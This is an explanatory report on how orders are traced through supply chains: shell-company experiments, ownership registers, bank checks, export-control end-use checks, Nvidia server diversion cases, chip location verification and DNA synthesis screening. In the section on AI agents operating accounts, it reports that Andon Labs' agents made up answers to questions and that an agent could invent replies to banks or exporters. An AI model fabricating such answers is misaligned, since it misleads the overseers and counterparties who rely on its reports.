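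Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and asked 1,264 incorporation firms in 182 countries to set up a company confidentially (*Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, 2013). These requests were part of a first round of more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms, described in *Global Shell Games*. The researchers randomly varied how risky the customer appeared, to see whether riskier customers would face more questions.

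*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment a decade later, and compares 7,146 approaches from the first round with about 5,400 from the second. It counts a reply as fully compliant if the firm asked for an authenticated copy of the owner's photo identification, partially compliant if an ordinary copy was enough, and non-compliant if the firm was willing to form the company without any identification.

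| Outcome, as a share of approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Full compliance | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Partial compliance | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Non-compliance | 8.7% | 10% |

Most firms never answered, so the rates look worse as a share of replies. In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and the figures for the second round work out at about a quarter. The researchers are cautious about this small difference because they searched for firms more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed in between. But there is no sign of improvement, even though many countries had tightened their laws.

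In both rounds, firms paid little attention to how risky the customer seemed. Firms in wealthy countries also did worse than their governments' reputations would suggest. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, tested 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that those in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied significantly less than those in developing countries. In the first round of the larger project, firms in offshore financial centres were the most careful.

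Some firms that asked for no documents by email might still have required a passport before filing the papers, although the researchers did follow up when a reply didn't mention documents. Most firms didn't reply, and their silence is harder to interpret. Some may have been screening out a suspicious stranger, while others may never take foreign clients or may have been busy.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues also compared the first-round results with a database of financial-secrecy laws. Firms tended to be more compliant in places with stricter laws. The researchers call the relationship relatively strong, but the laws statistically account for only about 17% of the variation between places. Knowing only what the law required would have given, at best, a rough idea of what a firm would ask for.

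The same team then set up 12 real shell companies in different countries and asked about 5,000 banks, and 7,000 intermediaries that arrange accounts, to take them on as customers, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some of the companies had features that should have worried a bank, and others looked harmless. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude in *Banking bad?* that banks distinguished at most marginally between high-risk and low-risk companies, both in how often they offered their services and in how often they properly identified the owners. The amount of money on offer also made little difference. ICIJ reports that signs of terrorist financing did lead to more refusals and more unanswered requests.

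The researchers think habit may be the explanation, since a bank that follows the same script with everyone will respond to neither risk nor profit. ICIJ also reports a finding that matters more for tracing orders. In about a third of the replies that asked for further documents, the banks did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so a representative's papers might have been enough. A bank could then have on file the genuine passport of a company's employee or adviser rather than its owner.

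### Who may look up an owner

Banks keep what they learn about company owners to themselves. A public register can make the same information available to others, and governments have disagreed about who should have access.

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a Treasury database of company owners for investigators, not the public. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final version of that exemption on 11 August 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Foreign companies that register to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. FinCEN also plans to delete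 the information it has already collected about Americans.

Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, points out that the US government is spelling out banks' duty to identify companies' owners after eliminating most requirements to report owners to the government itself. An American investigator who wants to know who owns a domestic company will often have to find its bank first.

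Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), 99.9% of businesses no longer have to report, and FinCEN is expected to finish deleting the data by February 2027. The Treasury says the Corporate Transparency Act gives it broad authority to exempt companies, Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* reports. American companies remain exempt for now despite the lawsuit, and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The Act is still law. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear small-business groups' challenges to it, MLex's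 *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports.

By contrast, the EU's new regulation requires every company created in the EU to report its beneficial owners to a central register and to report any change within 28 days. A bank that finds a discrepancy between the register and its own information generally has 14 days to report it. These reports give the registers a check they have often lacked. Findley, Gullo and colleagues noted in 2022 that the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and that public registers then did not require proof.

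An earlier EU directive opened the registers of company owners to the general public, but the EU's highest court struck that provision down on 22 November 2022 in two cases from Luxembourg. The court found that public access interfered with owners' fundamental rights, and that this interference was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate to its purpose (Court of Justice of the EU, *Anti-money-laundering directive*, 2022). According to PwC's *EU money laundering directive*, one of the court's concerns was that anyone can keep and pass on the data once they are public, which makes any abuse worse for the owner.

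### What open registers offer, and what they cost

Supporters of registers argue that they help investigators. The Illinois attorney general's office lists tracing dirty money, recovering stolen assets and uncovering bribes among the uses of the American database. Police can look up a company's owner there directly. Otherwise, they may need to find out which bank the company uses and then get its records from that bank, which takes time and may occupy several agencies if the company is one of a chain.

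Public access also means that a supplier could check a new customer before accepting an order, and a journalist could look into a company that the police have no interest in. Outsiders can find mistakes too. The entry for the resident of Heaven became a well-known example because anybody could see it.

However, a register also exposes many people who have done nothing wrong. The owner of a small family firm may have good reasons to keep strangers from learning what she owns. Reporting can also be expensive. A statement from West Virginia's attorney general, published by the West Virginia Press Association, cites a FinCEN estimate that reporting under the American Act would take small businesses more than 150 million hours and cost them nearly $30 billion in its first two years.

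The cost estimate is a reason to stop asking companies for new reports, but deleting the ones already filed saves them very little. The EU court objected to giving the whole public access, and limiting the register to banks and investigators largely meets that objection. The experiments suggest that verifying the entries is at least as important as how many people can read them, so a verified name in a register that only the police can see may be more useful than an unverified name in a public one.

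Even an open and accurate register would be of limited help to the plating shop with a brittle batch, because it would list the workshop's owners but not its customers.

### When an AI agent operates the account

The EU regulation specifies what a bank must collect about a human being, a legal entity, a trustee and any other organisation with legal capacity, but it doesn't list software. An AI agent therefore can't be the bank's customer in its own right, and the account that pays for its purchases belongs to a person or organisation that the bank should have identified.

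The rules are less clear about who is acting for that customer. A bank must identify "any person purporting to act on behalf of the customer" and verify their authority to do so. The purchasing manager fits this description, but her AI agent is not a person, so the most natural reading is that the bank identifies the manager and treats the software as her tool. These duties, as given on EUR-Lex, don't require the bank to ask whether software will be placing the orders. A bank must also carry out its checks when it doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer or someone the customer has authorised, but an AI agent that logs in with the manager's own details may never raise that doubt.

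Monitoring could catch some of AI agents' mistakes, but probably only the expensive ones. A bank would see the Stockholm café's purchase of 6,000 napkins as an ordinary payment to a wholesaler. A sudden run of payments to dozens of new suppliers would be more noticeable. The bank might then ask the customer to explain, and the answer would have to come from a person the bank had identified. An AI agent with access to the company's email could invent an answer, as Andon Labs' vending-machine agents did.

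Andon Labs' fifteen AI-run businesses each have their own US bank account, and their legal form affects how often a bank must identify their owners. If each business was a separate company, a bank would have to identify the beneficial owners of all fifteen. If one company opened all the accounts, FinCEN's exemption would let the bank identify that company's owners once and rely on that for the other accounts. In both cases, a payment to a supplier could be traced to an account with an identified owner, provided the bank carried out the required checks. A supplier still couldn't tell from the owner's name whether a human or the AI agent chose the goods. New "know your agent" services are meant to narrow this gap by telling sellers which AI agent they are dealing with.

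A platform that runs AI agents for many clients is a harder case, because the platform may be the account holder. The platform might give each client's agent a virtual IBAN, an extra account number that redirects payments to a main account. The EU regulation requires the bank that issues a virtual IBAN to identify whoever uses it. If a different bank holds the main account, that bank must be able to get the user's details within five working days. If the platform instead pays for all its clients' orders from a single ordinary account, the bank may know only the platform.

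## Export-control checks on the final user, and the Nvidia server cases

Unlike banks, which check who is paying, export-control officials check who will end up with the goods and what they will do with them. They therefore follow the order chain forwards, past the buyer to the end user. In the United States, much of this work is done by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that controls "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. No firm in the bracket example has BIS's powers to refuse a licence or send an officer abroad to inspect the goods.

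Two government audits from 2026 and a series of prosecutions over Nvidia servers give some idea of how well checks on the final user work. The servers run AI models, but in the published accounts people, not AI agents, ordered them.

### What an exporter has to find out

*Steps for Using the EAR*, a guide within the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The exporter first checks whether the item has a code on the Commerce Control List, which covers more sensitive goods. If it does, the code and the destination together show whether the exporter needs a licence. Other goods under BIS's authority, such as an ordinary zinc-coated bracket, fall into a catch-all class called EAR99.

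An exporter who applies for a licence must name the parties and obtain documents about the transaction. For some applications, these include a signed statement from the buyer's side. The eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, for example, requires one for major defence equipment going to countries other than China. Even where no statement is required, the Bureau of Industry and Security advises exporters to request an end-use certification and to keep copies of all documents and communications.

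Many of the other duties depend on what the exporter knows. Nobody, including firms that ship the goods or finance the sale, may go ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability, which the authorities can infer when someone deliberately avoids the facts.

In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", circumstances that suggest the goods may be going to the wrong place or person. Its examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive item that people normally finance, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. If there are no red flags, the exporter can rely on what the customer has said and has no general duty to "go behind" it. If there is a red flag, the exporter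 must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, then reassess all the information. An exporter who is still worried should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

The guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to stop customers from mentioning what they want the product for. Such a policy would not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

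For most sales, the duty to ask questions depends on what information happens to reach the seller. In the bracket example, the sourcing service gives the workshop a drawing and a delivery address, which contain little that could look suspicious. The ban on self-blinding targets firms that block information they would otherwise have received. Whether it affects a workshop whose customer never names the buyer is less clear.

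Whether a missing customer name is suspicious also depends on the product. Resellers routinely keep their customers' names from exporters, as the Census Bureau's advice shows. But BIS lists it as a red flag when a distributor with no factory orders chip-making equipment that the supplier would normally customise for the end user. The distributor can't be the end user, so the exporter has to find out who is.

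### Red flags and AI agents

An AI agent can set off several of these warnings just by doing its job badly. BIS tells exporters to be wary of customers who want a product without knowing how it performs, or whose orders don't suit their business. Andon Labs' café bought tomatoes by the case for fresh sandwiches, which was odd but not a sign of unlawful plans. An exporter who received a similarly odd order for lasers would still have to ask about it.

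When an exporter asks about the end use, the answer might come from the same AI agent that placed the order. Andon Labs' agents have made up answers to similar questions, so a fluent reply would not be enough to settle the doubt. A signed certification is better because it gives the exporter a named person who has vouched for the answer.

Sellers also use software, so a customer might tell an automated sales assistant something revealing that no employee reads. BIS warns that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but its guidance doesn't mention information received only by the company's software. A firm that set up its sales software to discard remarks about end use would come close to BIS's example of self-blinding.

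### A government visit in five steps

An end-use check is a government visit, before or after export, to confirm who has the goods and what they are used for. BIS calls a visit before export a pre-license check and one afterwards a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes five steps:

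1. **Targeting.** A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments, and submits proposed checks for approval.
2. **Scheduling.** The specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and the officer who will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy.
3. **Inspection.** The officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
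4. **Documentation.** The specialist records the results and recommends a rating within five days. A supervisor makes the final decision.
5. **Reporting.** If the result is bad or unclear, the specialist adds the parties to a watch list and takes further action, such as opening an investigative lead.

A favourable rating means that the end user has the item and is complying with the licence and the rules. An unfavourable rating means there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use or diversion to someone else. The officer rates a check as unverified if it could not be completed, for example because the company wouldn't cooperate, or because the officer couldn't find the business or establish what had happened to the goods.

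The auditors counted 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. BIS was already refusing licences for high-risk goods bound for those two countries, so specialists concentrated on shipments to other places that might be forwarded to Russia or Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
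| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 (80.5%) | 38 (5.6%) | 94 (13.9%) | 676 |

About one in seven of these 676 checks ended without an answer. The share of checks that involved a problem is 5.6% if all of those end users were legitimate and 19.5% if none were. The true share could be anywhere between the two, or outside that range if officers got some of the other ratings wrong.

### Records that went missing and visits that never took place

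The auditors examined 157 of the 676 checks, including every one with an unfavourable or unverified rating. For 111 of the 157, the case system lacked shipping papers or other supporting evidence. When the auditors asked, specialists found additional documents for 79, but for seven checks they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors had therefore approved some ratings without seeing the supporting photographs, emails or shipping documents.

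Follow-up was also uneven. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 involved parties who were never added to the watch list, and 23 involved parties who were added only after more than a year. BIS officials told the auditors that adding a party should take days, and blamed the workload when sanctions on Russia were expanding.

In one of the unverified checks, the company named in the export record didn't respond to the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the ultimate consignee was supposed to be. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, which warns exporters about companies that BIS has been unable to vouch for. The specialist never nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

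A second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 of these checks in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, while the United States sent 9,349,553 exports there, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. The yearly number ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

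Of the 642 checks, 99 stayed open for months or years, and 23 of those never took place. The 23 concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The public version of the report omits what the goods were, but BIS had selected them for checks because of concerns such as national security or weapons of mass destruction. Half of the other 76 checks had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, the delay kept Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results off the watch list.

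BIS's managers learned about the overdue checks from the auditors. The case system can't send reminders, so supervisors had to look through files one at a time. These clerical failures are in principle cheaper to fix than a shortage of officers. But an audit in 2020 had already found inconsistent selection and poor records, and the guides BIS wrote in response covered only data entry.

### Why the checks can't give a rate of diversion

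BIS doesn't choose its checks at random, so the 5.6% applies only to the shipments it checked and isn't an estimate of the share of all exports that go astray.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 exported shipments, or 2%, are diverted to the wrong user. BIS checks the 100 that look most suspicious and finds that 20 were diverted. That 20% rate is ten times the true one, and BIS has missed 180 diversions. If 1,000 shipments, or 10%, had been diverted and BIS were worse at choosing which ones to check, it could still find 20 in 100. The rate found in checks therefore can't show how common diversion is unless we also know how well BIS chooses its targets.

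BIS's actual selection is even harder to interpret because the eight specialists worked in different ways. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not say whether they used the agency's guidelines on priorities. None carried out a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices.

BIS could estimate the share of shipments that are diverted by checking a random sample. If it checked 500 relevant shipments and found that 5% had been diverted, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. But BIS carried out 2,988 checks of all kinds over the two years, so 500 would take up about a third of a year's visits, nearly all of them to companies that had done nothing wrong. A smaller random sample alongside the targeted checks might be a sensible compromise. Neither approach would help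 with unverified results or with an officer who is deceived during a visit.

In its reply to the first audit, BIS objected to comparing its checks with total exports, because most American exports are outside its authority and many others, such as farm products, don't justify a visit. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the one-in-14,600 figure for China. The 9.35 million exports include goods of every kind, so the coverage of sensitive goods must be higher. BIS also pointed out that it had only 11 export control officers abroad, in ten locations, supported by one analyst and some travelling agents.

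BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20% of those aimed at Russia and Belarus had "non-favorable" results. Most of those results were unverified checks, in which the officer couldn't tell what had happened. The results suggest that specialists were finding companies worth visiting, but they can't show how many such companies remained to be found.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the first audit. It rejected a proposed study of how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that BIS already sets annual targets and that Congress had recently provided money for more officers. BIS accepted both recommendations about China but disagreed that its enforcement there had been inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of that enforcement.

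### Which record had the wrong name

Federal prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips and servers that allegedly went to China without a licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five of them. Those five cases have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. Charges that have not led to a guilty plea or conviction remain allegations. The cases are relevant to tracing orders because different records are said to have pointed to the wrong end user.

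In a case in Tampa, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor bought graphics processing units (the chips used to train and run AI models) that were bound for China. They say the company had never completed a property deal. If so, the purchase record named a real company but was of little help in finding the user. The name alone should have prompted questions, because an estate agent buying advanced chips closely resembles BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers.

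Other cases concerned the stated destination. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments whose papers listed Malaysia or Singapore, to which exports did not need a licence at the time. The papers appeared valid when the goods left the United States, so an exporter or customs officer who had only those papers would have had no obvious reason to stop the shipment.

Prosecutors make a similar allegation against Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, whom agents arrested on 1 October 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers worth more than $300 million to China. An FBI official added that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. These are charges in an indictment, and no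 court has ruled on them.

The largest case involves people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. They are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a former general manager of its Taiwanese business; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

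Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say Chang remains at large.

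A new indictment, made public on 8 December 2026, adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers. If prosecutors are right, identifying the final users would require Megaspeed's customer records as well as the server maker's.

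In this case the alleged deception extended to inspections. Super Micro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers at a buyer in Southeast Asia in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already gone to China and that the inspectors had been misled. They make similar allegations about a Commerce Department visit that December. If the allegations are true, the company's inspection produced another false record instead of correcting the false paperwork.

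Other countries have prosecuted such cases too. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China.

Investigators evidently learned who was behind the names in these records, because they identified people to charge. But the cases, like targeted checks, can't show how often that happens, because undiscovered diversions don't lead to prosecutions.

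### Looking past the named buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has responded by asking exporters of advanced chips to find out much more about their customers. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) adds 11 red flags to the general list. Several concern the buyer's history, such as having never received advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022. Others concern the place of delivery. A home address is suspicious if the order is too large for personal use, and so is a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space to run the servers.

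The guidance also suggests asking the customer, before a sale, to state whether it plans to use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. If it plans to resell them, it would name the next customer and give an address. The customer would also promise to comply with the export rules and to impose them on its own customers. A named employee would sign, giving a job title, phone number and email address.

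Of the checks described so far, this comes closest to passing the end user's identity back up an order chain. It also gives the exporter a person to call. But much of it is advice, and BIS says exporters needn't replace procedures that already work. The exporter relies on the customer to tell the truth, so BIS recommends getting a written attestation from the data centre itself and, ideally, visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor.

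The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5, wherever the buyer is located. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Dubai orders advanced chips for a data centre there, the exporter needs a licence because the parent is headquartered in China.

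The requirement dates from November 2023, but exporters had reason to be confused because a later regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, moved it to a different part of the rules, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the new compliance requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that exporters must now establish who the ultimate parent is before they ship. This search differs from a bank's search for beneficial owners because it ends with a company and its headquarters and need not identify any individual.

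The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. That should make it harder for a shipment to avoid scrutiny just because its papers list Singapore as the destination, but many honest buyers in those countries must now wait for a licence.

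The same rule covers companies that rent a chip's computing power over the internet without ever taking delivery of the chip. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other listed places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

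Under these rules, the end user is therefore no longer just whoever has the goods. A server can be in the building named on the licence while the company that benefits from it is in another country.

### Checking where the chip is

Another approach is to check the chip's location, since a chip, unlike a bracket, is part of a computer that can respond to a message.

In one proposed design, a server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a key that no other chip has. The server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

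300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km

away, where the division by two allows for the journey there and back. If the server is in Singapore, the chip isn't in mainland China. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds is much less informative, because the limit is then 6,000 km, and both Singapore and Beijing are within that distance. Since ordinary network delays can slow down a reply from a chip next door, a fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is, but a slow one proves little.

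The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed mandatory location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software that could show customers where their chips were, but installing it was optional. The company has also argued that "kill switches" and back doors in chips would give attackers a way in. That is a reasonable objection to chips that can be switched off remotely, but verifying a chip's location by timing its reply doesn't require a kill switch.

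Location checks would have a big advantage over visits because they could cover every new chip every day. Officials could count the chips that did not respond, which would bring them closer to a rate of diversion than targeted checks could. They would still have to find out whether each of those chips had been diverted, had failed, was sitting in a warehouse or was in a secure facility with no internet connection. The system would need trustworthy servers close enough to the chips to give useful results, and its makers would have to protect the keys and software from tampering. Chips already in use might need an update that their owners do not want to install.

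Even a perfect system would show only where a chip is, not which company ordered it, who approved the purchase or which customer is renting it from abroad. A chip in Malaysia could be where its licence requires and still be used by a company that isn't allowed to buy it. The November rule therefore relies on data centres and exporters to check their customers, including who owns or controls those customers, wherever the chips are.

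### What applies to forty brackets

Suppose the workshop is in Ohio and the camera-stand firm is in Ireland, so the brackets are an American export. The metal is not sensitive, so the type of goods does not trigger a licence requirement. Several duties in the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide still apply, because they cover all goods under the agency's authority, including those classified as EAR99.

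| Duty | Advanced Nvidia server | Ordinary bracket (EAR99) |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence because of the item and its destination | For many destinations | Normally not |
| Get a licence because of the buyer's headquarters or parent | Yes, if in China or another listed place | No such general rule |
| Avoid barred parties, forbidden uses and embargoed countries | Yes | Yes |
| Look into red flags and not self-blind | Yes | Yes |
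| Get an end-user certification and a data centre's attestation | BIS recommends it | No specific recommendation |
| Put an export-control notice on the shipping papers | Yes | Normally not |
| Keep records for five years | Yes | Yes |

The exporter must therefore make sure the camera-stand firm isn't on a list of barred parties, and can't send the brackets if it knows they are for a missile. But unless something looks wrong, it doesn't have to ask what they are for, or whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. An order for forty cheap brackets from a company that makes camera stands looks normal. If the order were for four thousand, the exporter might call the company, but more likely about the price than about what the brackets are for.

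The plating shop has less to do because it sends the brackets back to the workshop and exports nothing, although it too would break the rules if it knowingly helped with a violation. If the brackets never left the United States, most of these duties would not arise. There are exceptions, such as a ban on Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programmes, which applies even when nothing is exported.

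The duty to keep records may be the most useful of these for tracing an ordinary order. An investigator who had one of the brackets four years later could expect the exporter to still have the records of the sale. Those would list the buyer and the consignee as the exporter knew them at the time, which might mean only the distributor if the sale went through one.

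## Rules for DNA orders that pass through several hands

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA much as the camera-stand firm buys brackets. A researcher uploads a file containing a sequence of DNA's four chemical letters, and a company makes the molecule and sends it by courier. But many DNA companies check both the sequence and the customer before making anything, a practice known as synthesis screening.

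DNA synthesis companies can check a product from its file. Software can compare the DNA sequence with known ones and show that it comes from, for example, a dangerous virus, whereas a drawing of a bracket doesn't show what the bracket will hold up. If there is a match, the company should find out who the customer is and what the work is for. The customer may have good intentions, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need these sequences too.

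Synthetic DNA is the closest precedent for tracing an AI agent's order. The check on a DNA order covers the goods, the person and the purpose together, and since 2023 the US government has advised everyone who handles the riskier sequences to repeat it for the next recipient.

### From company practice to government advice

Companies started screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, name Blue Heron Biotech, which opened in 1999, as one of the first. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the company tried software that compared orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. Because a customer's sequence can be a trade secret, the software didn't send orders to an outside database. A person followed up any serious match. The industry had no standard way of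 checking customers.

In 2009 companies disagreed over how thoroughly to screen DNA orders. One group wanted human experts to identify each order's closest known match. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed comparing orders automatically with a chosen list, which was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. They dropped the idea within months. That November the same two manufacturers and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members agreed to have an expert review possible pathogen orders, to collect each customer's institution and contact details, and to keep records for eight years.

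The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published similar advice in 2010. It also chose eight years, which is how long prosecutors have to bring charges under a law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful justification. The advice was voluntary, but a 2015 report found that most companies followed it. The advice applied only to companies that made double-stranded DNA and gave no role to customers who later passed the material on.

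When HHS asked for comments in 2020, respondents broadly supported covering those later transfers. The revised guidance of October 2023 applies to DNA and RNA. It makes recommendations to DNA companies, resellers, research institutions and individual scientists. It also covers manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

### Who checks whom

The 2023 guidance names the roles in an order chain. A provider makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA. A third-party vendor, such as a reseller, gets it from a provider and supplies it to others. The principal user is typically the scientist who orders the material for a project, and an end user is anyone who receives and works with it, including a collaborator. The principal user is not always the principal behind the order, because the scientist's university may buy and pay for the material.

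The guidance recommends that sellers verify the identity of every customer. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the seller should also verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Sequences of concern include those from pathogens and toxins that the government regulates, and other sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity.

The *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023), from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, lists the evidence a seller can use. Proof that the customer's institution has reviewed and approved the research may be enough by itself. For a foreign order, the signed statement from the consignee and purchaser that exporters collect for some licences may also be enough by itself. Weaker evidence, such as a publication record and a research plan, can count in combination. To respect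 privacy, ASPR asks sellers to focus on professional information and collect personal details only as needed to establish who each recipient is.

These questions can reveal who wanted the goods, which a bank check would miss. A DNA company that follows the guidance learns the scientist's name, her employer and the purpose of the work, and may be able to confirm them with a biosafety officer who knows the project.

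DNA sellers should also be warier of secrecy than sellers of ordinary goods. For sequences of concern, ASPR lists an unusual request to keep the final destination confidential as a red flag. If the seller can't resolve its doubts, it should refuse the order and contact the FBI.

### One gene, a reseller and a collaborator

Suppose Dr. Keller, a plant scientist at an American university, is developing a test for a crop disease and needs a gene from the organism that causes it. The government regulates the organism, and the gene is a sequence of concern. Her university buys its laboratory supplies through a reseller, which gets its DNA from a provider.

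Under the 2023 guidance, Keller tells the reseller about the sequence when she orders, and attaches her grant number and the approval of her university's biosafety committee. The reseller verifies her identity, screens the sequence and reviews the documents, holding the order if anything is missing. The reseller then orders from the provider, which screens the sequence again and verifies the reseller. Once both are satisfied, the provider makes the DNA and the reseller supplies it to Keller.

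A few months later, a colleague at another university asks Keller for a sample. She is now in the seller's position, so she should check that her colleague has a legitimate use for the gene, tell him that it is a sequence of concern, and keep a record of the transfer. If he passes it on, he should do the same.

In a similar example from ASPR's guide, a scientist offers a sample to a colleague she met at a conference. He gives a home address, which makes her uneasy, so she asks why. He explains that he is moving to a new university, and she confirms on the university's website that it has hired him to chair a department. She sends the sample to his new laboratory and files a record with her own institution. Because she knows the field and has read his publications, she can make a more personal check than a bank or an export office could.

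Each party in Keller's chain mainly checks the next one. The guide's closest example to a resale is a scientist who sells biological products as a side business and gets the DNA for one of them from a university facility. The facility checks the scientist, who checks her customer. The example doesn't mention anyone giving the facility the customer's name. An investigator may therefore have to reconstruct Keller's order from several sets of records.

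| Record held by | People or firms it should name |
|---|---|
| Provider | The reseller, and whoever is on the delivery label |
| Reseller | Keller and her university |
| Keller's university | Her colleague and his laboratory |
| The colleague | Anyone he gives the gene to |

The DNA records are still much better than those for the brackets. They should include the sequence, the contact person, the receiver, the evidence about the customer and the reason for accepting the order. Anyone who passes the DNA on after the last commercial sale, where a paper trail would normally end, should also keep a record.

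The guidance recommends keeping records for at least three years, and for longer, such as eight years, if that isn't too burdensome. Suppose the provider and reseller choose eight years and Keller's university chooses three. Someone who traces the gene five years later can establish that Keller bought it, but may find no record that her colleague received it. Because the guidance is voluntary, a missing record may not break any rule.

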